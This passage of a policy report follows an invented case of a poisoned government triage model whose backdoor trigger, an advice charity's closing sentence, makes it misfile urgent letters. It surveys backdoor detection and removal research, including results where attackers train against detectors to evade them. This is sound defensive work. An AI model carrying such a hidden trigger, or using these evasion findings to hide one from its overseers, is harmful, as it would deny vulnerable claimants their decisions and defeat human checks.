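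NIST notes a tension between recovering quickly and watching an attacker for longer. Investigators can keep watching the suspect model if it runs without affecting decisions, as a standby does in a shadow run. But the model still receives personal data, so this is a bad choice if the attacker might be able to read its inputs.

By the afternoon of day 1, the team has removed the model's permission to close records. The benefits, tax, housing and veterans' agencies have switched to the hosted standby, and the triage model receives copies of their documents. The courts and immigration services have no standby they can trust, so they keep using the model, but staff read every document it marks for filing. The team suspends the medical version and the courts' small model, whose work is light enough for staff to take over, and warns the contractor's council.

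### Preserving the evidence

Before anyone attempts a repair, the team copies the model's weights, training data, standing instructions, gateway logs and access records. It then calculates a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that it can later show that nobody has altered the evidence. The team stores the copies where the model's builders cannot access them, because a builder may be responsible for the poisoning. For the same reason, it copies the contractor's deliveries before questioning the contractor.

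Routine maintenance can destroy evidence. The gateway deletes its logs after 120 days, and the current model, version 3, went into service 105 days before the alarm. The team has to stop the deletion within two weeks or lose the record of the first affected documents. Rolling back to an earlier version can also overwrite the suspect files, so the team has to copy them first.

NIST advises recording what investigators do and what they find, and protecting the integrity of both records. This matters even if nobody expects a prosecution, because a claimant whose letter disappeared may later need to prove that the agency received it.

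### Looking for the fault

Provenance checks, which compare data with records of where it came from and who changed it, are the easiest place to start. On day 2, the team finds that the hash of the training file matches the one the contractor supplied. The file has not changed since delivery, but its contents may have been false from the beginning. Provenance checks have no general detection rate because they can catch any change made after the supplier signed for the data but miss anything that was already wrong.

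The next method compares the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), without having to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. The method then measures how strongly those changes respond to each token (a word or part of one) in the model's vocabulary. It compares the results with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

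These tests used small models and artificial tasks. Khilar also tried to defeat the method by adding a penalty for detection to the attacker's training. Detection then failed every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. Differences in training caused false alarms on two of six clean models until Khilar adjusted for those differences. An agency would need to keep its base checkpoint and make some clean fine-tuned models in advance.

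Comparing the suspect model with one of another lineage can work even when investigators don't have the exact base model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the copy learns only the ordinary behaviour. Investigators then give both models a wider range of prompts and examine the ones where their internal activity differs most.

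The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight backdoors tested. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive love of Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for random order. It scored 0.40 for a backdoor triggered by a fixed marker, compared with 0.17 for random order. The researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. An agency looking for an obscure phrase might not have such prompts in its collection.

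Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker could evade their method only by weakening the backdoor, whereas the attacker in Khilar's tests did not have to. One likely reason is that the attacker in Khilar's tests trained against the exact measurement, while theirs didn't know which prompts the defender would use or how the clean copy would turn out. An agency should therefore use more than one method and keep its settings unpublished.

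Models can also be compared while they work. *SpecGuard* (2026) measures how often a large model accepts the next words that a smaller "draft" model predicts. When a trigger appears, the acceptance rate suddenly drops. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered requests looked normal, but the drop can shrink or even reverse if the draft model has learnt the same backdoor. In the six-agency case, the courts' small model would be useless for this comparison because it learnt from the triage model's decisions.

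Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise training text. It prompts the suspect model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether each one captures the model's attention and makes its answer unusually predictable. It works best when a trigger always leads to the same response, such as "no action" from a triage system. A backdoor that subtly changed the wording of letters would be harder to find. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

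Attribution methods are meant to link a model's answer to the examples that shaped it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested one such method for detecting inputs that contain a trigger. With a simple trigger that the model had learnt well, this method and its rivals all scored above 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rival methods, which use only the model's internal activity, had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context.

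| Method | What investigators need | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | Signed records and hashes | No general rate | Misses data that was false when signed |
| Comparison with an earlier checkpoint | Weights of the suspect and its base, and some clean fine-tuned models | A trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | An attacker who trains against the test |
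| Comparison with another lineage | Internal activity of both models | Ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.85, against 0.17 to 0.31 by chance | Needs test prompts close to the trigger |
| Live disagreement | A clean draft model | Up to 0.3% of triggered requests looked normal | A draft model with the same backdoor |
| Backdoor scanner | Model files | 36 of 41 poisoned models, no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Backdoors with variable responses |
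| Attribution | The model and reference examples | Above 0.94 for a simple trigger | Little advantage over simpler methods on easy triggers |

The results in the table mostly come from backdoors that worked nearly every time. Reese and colleagues report that four detectors that were perfect on one set of language models did much worse on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. In separate tests on question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who sends many letters, even if the model misfiles only a third of them. The programme also didn't test models with more than seven billion weights, and its final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem.

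On day 3, a comparison with the base model puts part of an advice charity's name at the top of the list. The charity ends its clients' letters with a standard sentence, so investigators add it to copies of 200 urgent letters. The model marks 188 of the copies "no action", but only 6 of the originals. A text search then finds 310 letters with that sentence in the training file, all labelled "no action".

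This proves that the model has a dangerous fault, but not that somebody planted it. The contractor's staff might have been told to label the charity's letters as duplicates of forms that the agency already had. The team then learns that one account uploaded 290 of the letters in a single evening and that most of them had never been sent to any agency, which points to sabotage. Whether the fault was planted matters to the police and the contractor, but the model needs the same quarantine either way.

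### When the model belongs to a vendor

If the agencies had rented the triage model as a closed hosted service, they could have run the test with the 200 letters but little else. They couldn't have read its weights, compared them with an earlier checkpoint, run Microsoft's scanner or searched the vendor's training data. They also couldn't have confirmed that the vendor was still serving the same model as in June.

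An agency can still keep its own logs, send the same test documents every week, compare the answers with another vendor's, and stop using the model at any time. For anything more, it needs the vendor to keep an exact copy of the suspect version, search the training data, run the weight-based tests and allow an outside examiner to check the results. The agency should also ask which other products share the base model and whether other customers have reported similar faults. NIST notes that a supplier may notice an attack before any single customer does, because it can compare events across customers. It also warns that the supplier's own staff or systems may be the source of the problem.

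The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that buyers require model providers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a vendor that had never looked for poisoning could sign it honestly. During an investigation, an account of the vendor's tests and their results would be more useful.

### Rollback, retraining, unlearning or replacement

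Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is the fastest remedy if the agency has kept a version that predates the poisoning. In the case, version 2 was trained without the contractor's documents and passes the test with the charity's sentence. The courts and immigration services return to it on day 4. Version 2 doesn't recognise two forms introduced since it was trained, so staff sort those by hand. Rollback would not have helped if the fault had been in the base model, because version 2 would have had it too.

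Retraining takes longer but keeps the improvements. The team starts again from the clean base model and must decide how much training data to discard. Removing only the 310 letters would leave anything else the attacker added, so the team removes all the contractor's documents and pays its own staff to relabel a sample. Retraining a fine-tuned model takes days. If the poison were in the pretraining data, only the developer could retrain the model.

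Agencies should find and remove the poisoned examples wherever they can, rather than rely on adding clean documents. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest adding enough clean documents during training to outnumber the poisoned examples and remove their effect on the model, but this barely helped in a later fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues.

Unlearning tries to remove the bad behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It gained a poor reputation in 2024, when several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor in Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments. Later results are more mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training has improved removal in tests, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. Reese and colleagues find some techniques promising but conclude that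 complete removal is still unsolved, because nobody can be sure that a treated model is clean.

Finding a trigger also doesn't show how to disable it. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the test had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German at a trigger. The internal features that identified a triggered prompt almost perfectly didn't necessarily control the switch, but suppressing certain other features stopped it. Unlearning is therefore best kept for models that the agency can't retrain or replace, and people should still approve the results.

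Replacing the model with one of a different lineage is the right choice when the agency suspects the base model or its vendor, or when nobody can explain the fault. The replacement needs its own security tests, and the agency should check that it won't learn from the same poisoned file.

### Tests for readmission

The retrained model, version 4, is ready on day 12. The team wrote down the readmission criteria a week earlier, so agencies impatient to get their model back couldn't lower the standard after seeing the test results. People who didn't build the model run the tests.

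Version 4 must sort ordinary documents as accurately as version 3 did, but meeting this requirement shows only that it is useful. *Protecting the Integrity of AI* (Brooks, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a medical model's training text with misinformation. The model became more likely to give harmful advice but scored as well as clean models on standard tests.

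Testers next check the known trigger by adding the charity's sentence to copies of 500 urgent documents. Version 4 must treat each copy the same way as its original. If it always does, testers can be 95% confident that the sentence changes the result for fewer than 0.6% of such documents. They repeat the test with parts of the sentence, misspellings and translations, because Microsoft found that incomplete triggers often activate a backdoor too.

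Testers also look for undiscovered triggers by repeating the scan and the weight comparison and adding at least one method that the investigation didn't use. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the model is clean. Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that someone who constructs a model's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical test, at least in certain kinds of network. Those proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison training data, as happened here. The strongest evidence that version 4 is clean is therefore that the team knows where the bad documents came from and has removed that source.

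For two weeks, version 4 sorts copies of live documents without affecting decisions, and staff read a sample of those on which it disagrees with the hosted standby. It then returns to the veterans' agency, which receives the fewest documents, and people there approve every filing it proposes. The other agencies follow one at a time. The last step is to restore the model's permission to close records. If it fails a test at any stage, it goes back to sorting copies.

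The derived models don't return to service automatically when version 4 passes its tests. The benefits department has to rebuild its medical version from version 4, and the courts service has to correct the decisions its small model was trained on. Both models then go through the same tests as version 4.

If the second test on day 2 had been negative and the investigation had found nothing, version 3 could have returned within days. The team would still have kept the evidence and a record of the alarm, in case another scanner later flagged the same model.

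### Reviewing the decisions people received

Repairing the model does not help people whose letters it has already misfiled, so the agencies also have to review the exposure window, the period in which the suspected model may have affected decisions. For the six agencies, this window runs from when version 3 went into service to day 1, when the standby or staff took over. The benefits department's medical version and the council's parking product have separate windows.

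Version 3 sorted 2.25 million documents over 75 working days and filed 450,000 of them. Reading all the filed documents would take staff 22,500 hours, so they start with those most likely to have been filed wrongly. A text search finds the charity's sentence in 1,140 documents, of which the model filed 1,060. Staff can read those 1,060 in 53 hours, beginning with eviction notices and other documents with deadlines.

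The attacker may have planted other triggers, so the hosted standby sorts all the remaining filed documents again. Its results differ from version 3's for about 9,000 documents, which staff read in 450 hours. Staff then read a random sample of 3,000 from the documents that both models sorted the same way. If they find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, though up to about 440 misfiled documents could remain.

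When staff find a misfiled document, they have to trace the decisions that followed it, and a person who wasn't involved should make those decisions again. The housing agency may have refused a tenant help because her evidence "never arrived", and the benefits department may then have relied on that refusal. The agencies should treat every document as received on the day it arrived, reopen any appeal deadlines that have passed and write to the people affected without waiting for complaints, since those people probably don't know there is anything to complain about. NIST advises organisations to notify affected parties as laws and contracts require, but an agency may owe people an explanation even where no law requires notice.

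The count also shows a weakness in the day 1 calculation. The model misfiled about 14 of the charity's letters a day, far fewer than the 300 that officials had feared. At £800 each, the harm was about £11,300 a day, less than three times the cost of using the standby. If officials had guessed the number correctly, they would have left the model in service after the first alarm. A calculation based on total harm can easily miss a narrow attack on a few vulnerable people, so agencies should give extra weight to harm that falls repeatedly on one group, and should always order the cheap second test.

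## What a second model or vendor costs

In the six-agency case, a tested standby cut the daily cost of isolating the triage model from £30,000 to £4,000. But the standby also costs money on the days when nobody needs it. Public-sector figures for this are rare. No US agency appears to have published what it spent on replacing Claude in 2026. Joe Saunders, the contractor who estimated how long certification would take, called the cost "substantial" in the Reuters report carried by Military Times, but gave no figure. The evidence is better on time, code and lost functions.

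### Costs that come once and costs that come every year

The amounts in this table are invented. They describe a standby for the triage model, bought from a second vendor.

| Cost | When | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Once | Connecting applications, tools and filters to the second model | £120,000 |
| Security approval | Once | Examining the model, its host and its vendor | £150,000 |
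| Prompt rewriting | Once | Adapting the standing instructions | £40,000 |
| Data migration | Once | Converting files and building a second search index | £30,000 |
| Baseline tests | Once | Caseworkers' agreed answers, and a first comparison of the two models | £60,000 |
| Repeat tests | Yearly | Checking both models again after updates | £50,000 |
| Licence | Yearly | Access to the model | £10,000 |
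| Reserved capacity | Yearly | Room for the full workload on the day of a switch | £40,000 |
| Monitoring | Yearly | Health checks, logs and security alerts | £20,000 |
| Staff training | Yearly | Switching exercises, and practice with the second model | £30,000 |

If the department spreads the one-off £400,000 over four years, the standby costs £250,000 a year.

Four years may be optimistic, because vendors retire their models. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) write in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that their employer, the software company Verint, has had to replace models about every 12 months. Their example is a customer-service system that answers 5.3 million questions a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku. Eleven candidates had passed the company's vetting on privacy, bias, licensing and price, but two couldn't reliably produce the output format the system needed. To compare the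 others, three assessors marked 146 answers by hand, and the team used their marks to estimate how often an automatic grader was wrong. The team chose two replacements, because the cheapest model that worked in every region couldn't process files. Casey and colleagues expected the new arrangement to cost less and to answer at least as well.

Much of this work takes less time with practice. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model version the first time. Later moves took a couple of weeks, once it had a fixed set of tests and a guide to adapting its prompts.

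The amount of new code a switch requires depends on what people have built around the model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 5,139 changes in open-source projects that matched the retirement of a model or service by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Among projects whose model had already been retired, those that only sent prompts typically added 6 lines of code. Projects whose models used tools added 63, those that searched documents added 155, and those with fine-tuned models added 693. These figures are rough, because a manual check found that only 62% of the matched changes were genuine moves away from a retired model. Most projects also stayed with the same vendor, and the figures don't include the work of getting security approval.

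Kim also concludes that a layer like a gateway makes the change smaller, but his medians don't clearly support this. The median change was 20 lines in projects that already had such a layer and 8 in those without, perhaps because the projects with one were larger. The layer didn't make people act sooner, as about 70% of changes came after the shutdown date with or without it. A department with a gateway therefore still needs somebody whose job includes watching for retirement notices, and if it has two vendors, there are two sets of notices to watch.

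### Replacing Claude in US agencies

The State, Treasury, Health and Housing departments and the Pentagon began switching within days of the order to stop using Anthropic's products, according to The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*. A source in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* said the State Department's chatbot had information up to June 2025 when it ran on Claude, so the move to GPT-4.1 set it back thirteen months. Employees who had set up customised assistants on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them. The Decoder calls GPT-4.1 outdated, so most of the setback probably came from the model the department had ready, and a standby kept up to date might have avoided it.

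A source close to Palantir told *Scientific American* that it was simple to replace one model with another on a classified Pentagon network. The swap takes minutes, according to the magazine's article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But the replacement first had to pass security reviews, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

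Users then have to learn the new model's faults. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which kinds of answers to double-check. Kahn expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She worried that this would briefly increase automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The staff with the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. This was an expert's prediction at the start of the change, and nobody has published a count of the errors that followed.

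In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take over a month just to begin moving the tools used for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that commanders could ask for an exemption from the 180-day removal deadline only if no viable alternative existed, and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

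The department missed its deadline by more than a month. It told the BBC in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. Several people said staff had still been using Claude the week before, in work that included intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also described its use through Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said in September that Maven's move was complete "months ago". Both accounts can be true only if the recent use was outside Maven. Kahn took the delay as evidence that such models are "not just plug and play".

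Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. In March, a contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither Sankar nor Michael is a neutral judge, because Sankar's company sells Maven and Michael led the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon has released no test results that would settle the matter.

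The seven months from order to completion reflect reluctance as well as technical difficulty. Reuters found staff deliberately delaying because they were still building workflows on Claude. The head of technology at one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. A department that wanted to switch and had an approved standby could probably have done so much faster.

### What carries over to another model

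Developers tune prompts by trial and error, or with software that keeps rewriting a prompt as long as a model's test score rises. Research on moving such prompts to other models has produced mixed results, but few severe failures. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models on whether one statement follows from another, using prompts that had been optimal for a different model. Accuracy was 1.4% lower on average than without the borrowed prompt. But the models changed their answers on nearly a tenth of the questions, which a department would miss if it looked only at average accuracy.

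*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models. Of 49 such transfers, 31 improved the receiving model's results, 16 made them worse and two made no difference. One model's prompt helped all seven of the others. Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made results worse for five other models. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found a similar risk on reasoning tasks. Prompts tuned for a DeepSeek model usually helped Llama and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases GPT-4.1 did worse than with the untuned prompt. A department should therefore keep the untuned version of each prompt as well as the tuned one.

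A model's size is a poor guide to how well prompts tailored to it will work on other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to what one model needed and tried them on five others. Prompts shortened for a small Gemma model worked best, with an average score of 96.7%, while those shortened for a mid-sized Qwen model worked worst.

Evidence from a working service is more reassuring. Casey and colleagues tried several ways of adapting their Claude prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, including Amazon's optimisation tool, and none was clearly better than the unchanged prompt. On one of their two test sets, the tool's version lowered the rate of correct answers by about 3 percentage points. This suggests spending less on rewriting prompts and more on testing them.

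Models also differ in how reliably they follow instructions when pressed to abandon them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found gaps of 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points between three models, GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek. If a 3.3-point gap applied to the triage service's 30,000 documents a day, it would affect about 1,000 of them.

Agents are harder to move because they depend on a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. *OneDayAgent* (2026) ran five models from different vendors in the same harness on 104 tasks. All five could do useful work, but their quality and speed varied widely. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) compared models across four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four. An agency that keeps its old harness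 when it changes vendors may therefore underrate the new model, and should test model and harness together.

Another problem is that a model that takes over halfway through a case may copy the habits of the one it replaces. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model take over a series of linked tasks from another, such as planning a trip over several sessions. The second model received a full record of the earlier work and tended to follow the first in matters such as how it worded searches or whether it checked a budget. Weak models generally did better when given a strong model's record, and strong models did worse when given a weak one's. Summarising the record helped the strong models. A larger Qwen model that took over from a smaller one completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 29.9% with summaries, still less than when it did all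 the work itself. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, summaries cut its score from 28.6% to 14.7%.

Summarising every record is therefore the wrong rule for an ordinary failover. Choi and colleagues' result is a reason for caution after a suspected compromise, although they didn't test poisoned models. A standby that reads the suspect model's reasoning might repeat its faults, so it should start again from the claimant's original documents.

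### Access for a dollar or less

Under the OneGov deals of August 2025, an agency could get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together for $2.47. Adding a second vendor at that price costs almost nothing, but critics worry about the cost of leaving a vendor.

Garland explains that the deals generally cover the vendor's own chat pages and exclude API access. Without an API, an agency can't put its own gateway between staff and the model, so it can't send the same request to a standby or switch vendors automatically. Staff instead build up saved conversations, shared prompts and customised assistants inside the vendor's product. When the introductory price ends, the agency has to pay the new price or rebuild all of that elsewhere. If rebuilding would cost £500,000, the vendor can charge up to £500,000 more than an equally good rival before leaving saves any money.

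Garland calls this "cognitive incumbency", because an agency that replaces its system loses what the system has learnt to do for it. He also expects staff to grow emotionally attached to assistants designed to please them. He warns of where this could lead by analogy with the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has a Microsoft software contract worth $930 million a year after decades of dependence, but he doesn't base the warning on AI contracts. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, made the lock-in argument in formal protests against the deals. The Government Accountability Office dismissed the protests for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on his argument.

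GSA defends OneGov by citing savings, which it puts at $1.1 billion in the first year. The vendors can point out that agencies are free to leave, since OpenAI's next agreement charges only for use. An agency with heavy use could still see its bill rise from one dollar to a large sum, but one that prefers a rival can stop ordering. Sankar credits the ability to choose and switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth, which suggests that some buyers will pay to avoid lock-in.

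The events of 2026 support GSA's argument where staff mostly used a chat page. The Department of Health and Human Services had Claude under the $1 deal and disabled it within days. The critics' argument is stronger for customised assistants and agents, which people at the State Department and the Pentagon had to move or lose. But Maven, the hardest system to move, wasn't a product of the $1 deals, so the difficulty of moving it is weak evidence about introductory pricing. The real test will come when agencies that have built a lot on a cheap product face their first full-price renewal. Contract terms can reduce the danger, but agencies can get them most easily before they depend on the vendor.

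Lack of access to AI tools can slow work even before anyone leaves. An anonymous official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took four hours on government systems, and blamed GenAI.mil's lack of an API and agents.

### When a standby pays for itself

Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of losing the triage model for 120 working days, a little less than the Pentagon's 180-day deadline. The figures are invented, like those in the cost table. Over that time, sorting by hand would cost £3.6 million and using the standby would cost £480,000, a saving of £3.12 million. The department would then have to set up one more model whether or not it had a standby, so that cost roughly cancels out.

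A 10% chance of saving £3.12 million is worth £312,000 a year, which is more than the £250,000 the standby costs. But some events that remove the first model will also remove the standby. For example, both models may have learnt from the same poisoned file, or one order may cover both vendors.

| Share of losses that also disable the standby | Reduction in expected loss per year | Left after paying £250,000 | Yearly chance of loss at which the standby breaks even |
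|---|---|---|---|
| None | £312,000 | £62,000 | 8% |
| 20% | £249,600 | −£400 | 10% |
| 60% | £124,800 | −£125,200 | 20% |

If the two models share a fifth of their losses, the standby costs slightly more than it saves. If they share more than half, the department should look for a different standby or spend the money on staff. A cheaper standby closely related to the main model could easily cost more in shared losses than it saves in price.

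The calculation includes only wages, so it probably undervalues the standby. Sorting by hand would take about 200 full-time people, and no agency could find and train that many overnight, so letters would pile up. If the standby also prevented £26,000 a day of harm from those delays, each break-even chance in the table would halve.

Agencies could also share a standby and its security approval, which would make it cheaper for each of them but leave them all with the same backup.

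### The case for one well-defended system

Every vendor an agency adds brings employees with access to the agency's systems, code that needs security updates, and another route by which personal data leaves the agency. Someone has to check all of these. If an agency has five security specialists, they can study one system closely or two less closely.

The effect depends on whether an attacker needs to compromise one vendor or both. Suppose a single vendor's system has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, and splitting the specialists' time between two vendors raises that to 3% for each. If both vendors hold the same case files, compromising either one leaks them, so the chance of a leak rises from 2% to 5.9%. The chance of losing every model falls from 2% to 0.09%, assuming the attacks are independent. If a leak would do £10 million of harm, the extra risk adds an expected cost of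 about £390,000 a year, more than the standby in the example would save.

Neglect of the standby model is a realistic worry. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two model retirements. They made 73% of their changes after the shutdown date, both the first time and on later occasions. Only 4.5% of the changes he studied mentioned a set of tests for the new model. A benefits department ought to do better than these open-source projects, many of which are probably run by volunteers, but an idle standby is still easy to neglect.

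Relying on a single model or vendor is the better choice for services that hold very sensitive records and can stop for a few weeks without hurting anyone, such as a tool that summarises old child-protection files for inspectors. It is also better for ordinary office tools at small agencies, where staff can go back to typing their own letters and nobody has time to maintain a second system.

Securing a single model isn't enough for services such as emergency payments or identity checks, which people can't do without for long. Security work makes a compromise less likely, but it can't stop a government from withdrawing a model. An agency would still have received the order to stop using Claude, no matter how carefully it had defended the model.

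Some services are both sensitive and urgent, such as one that sorts new reports of children at risk. These need a backup that gives as few additional people as possible access to the files. Trained staff with a written procedure are the safest choice if there are enough of them. An open-weight model on the department's own machines keeps the data inside the department but adds software to maintain. The department could also approve a second vendor, test its model on invented records, and send it real cases only after switching to it. This keeps the files from the second vendor until they are needed, but the department would know less about how the model handles real reports.

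## Buying rules and authority over shared models

A department can estimate what a standby is worth to itself, but not to the government as a whole, because that depends on what other departments have bought. If many of them have chosen the same standby, its vendor may not have the capacity to serve them all. Each additional department that chooses it makes it less reliable for the others, without losing anything itself.

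In an answer about reliance on large technology companies, a minister said in May 2026 that British departments "are responsible for their own contracting" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). This gives each department a reason to seek good value, but it makes nobody responsible for adding up the contracts to see how much government relies on each model. Vendors can't do this either, because each knows its own customers but often not who uses the products that other companies build on its model. Only a central body that can demand answers from every department can work out the total.

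### What the central inventory needs

The central body needs an inventory of models, with one entry for each service. The example below describes an invented benefits assistant.

| Field | Example entry | What officials can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Answers 6,000 people a day; can stop for one day without serious harm | How urgent a failure is |
| Model version | The exact version, and the date it went live | When a suspected fault could have begun |
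| Lineage | Base model, fine-tuning file, and any models whose outputs trained it | Which other services might have the same fault |
| Host | Cloud company, data-centre region and gateway | Which services would stop in the same outage |
| Standby | Model, host, and the date of the last timed switch | Whether the backup works, and who else relies on it |
| Owner | A named official who can stop the service, and a deputy | Whom to telephone |

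Product names reveal little about the underlying models or how they are hosted. HMT-GPT, an internal tool for Treasury staff, is built on Claude and ChatGPT, according to a June 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). The answer identifies two vendors, but not the model versions, the hosts or whether one model can take over from the other.

Gateways can report model versions automatically, but somebody has to ask vendors about lineage, and if a vendor won't answer, the inventory should record "unknown". Officials can calculate the risk twice, once as if the unknown models were unrelated to the others and once as if they shared a base model, to see how much the missing information matters. They should publish only a summary, because an attacker could use the full inventory to choose which model to target.

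### Measuring concentration by critical service

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share. The index is 1 if one supplier has the whole market and lower if several share it. If officials apply the index to spending, it can lead them to focus on the wrong supplier.

In this invented government, a service is critical if people suffer serious harm when it stops for more than a day.

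| Service | Yearly spending | Vendor | Base model | Host | Tested standby | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff drafting tool | £8.0m | A | Alder | North | None | No |
| Identity checks | £0.8m | B | Birch | South | None | Yes |
| Emergency payments | £0.6m | C | Birch | South | Alder, on North | Yes |
| Child-protection reports | £0.4m | D | Birch | North | None | Yes |
| Benefit changes | £0.2m | A | Alder | North | None | Yes |

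Vendor A receives 82% of the money, and the index for spending is 0.68. An official who looked only at spending would worry about vendor A, mostly because of a drafting tool that staff could do without. Each of the four critical services has a different vendor, so the index for those services, counted by vendor, is 0.25, the lowest possible for four services. But three of the four use the Birch base model, which vendor B developed and vendors C and D adapted, so the index counted by base model is 0.63.

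A single index still can't show what would happen in a particular failure, so officials should also remove one component at a time and count the critical services that stop, including those that depend on other services. In this example, people must pass the identity check to reach emergency payments or report a benefit change, so both stop when the identity check does. Teachers and police officers send reports about children by another route, which doesn't depend on the identity check.

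| What fails | Critical services that stop now | With Alder, on North, as a standby for identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| A compromise of Birch | 4 | 1 |
| Vendor B withdraws its service | 3 | 0 |
| An outage at South | 3 | 0 |
| An outage at North | 2 | 2 |
| A compromise of Alder | 1 | 1 |

The emergency payments team has bought and tested a standby, but it is useless in the first three failures because nobody can log in. The team's users would therefore benefit most from a standby for the login service, which someone else runs. The payments team has no budget to buy that standby and may not know it is missing.

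The example gives each service equal weight. Weighting by users instead would give child protection almost no weight, since few people report a child at risk on any one day. Officials should list the number of people affected beside the number of services rather than merge the two into one score.

### What the British government knows

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the technology department, DSIT, kept a register of AI systems across government. The minister pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The answer to an earlier question about which language models the public sector used also referred to ATRS records (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025).

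The ATRS is useful for citizens who want to know how a tool works, and its template has fields for the model's name and version. But it covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, so many staff tools fall outside it. DSIT did publish a record for Redbox, and departments are still adding records in stages. Each record describes one tool as it was when the record was written. It doesn't show which other tools would fail with it or what would replace it.

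The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found a similar lack of information about spending. *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) puts public-sector spending on digital technology at over £26 billion a year. Joe Hill of the think-tank Re:State told the committee that attempts to map this spending take so long that officials don't want to repeat them every year. The committee said the public sector depended on a few large providers, naming Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". These findings are good evidence of lock-in to digital suppliers in general, but they don't show how many services share an AI model.

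The committee wanted a "period of over-correction", with mandatory re-competition of contracts and a fully costed plan by the end of 2026 for leaving Palantir's NHS data platform, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026) reported that the committee also called it "irresponsible" to go ahead with digital ID before reducing the dependence on a few suppliers. The invented identity check above shows why a login system needs this caution.

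The government accepted part of this in its response, which the committee described in an October notice reproduced in WiredGov's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in, using more open standards and stronger internal skills, but neither promised nor ruled out using the break clause in Palantir's contract. It also said that its financial systems couldn't produce yearly figures for each department's spending on digital transformation. So Britain can't yet calculate even the spending measure properly, though it could build an inventory of critical services without waiting for better accounts.

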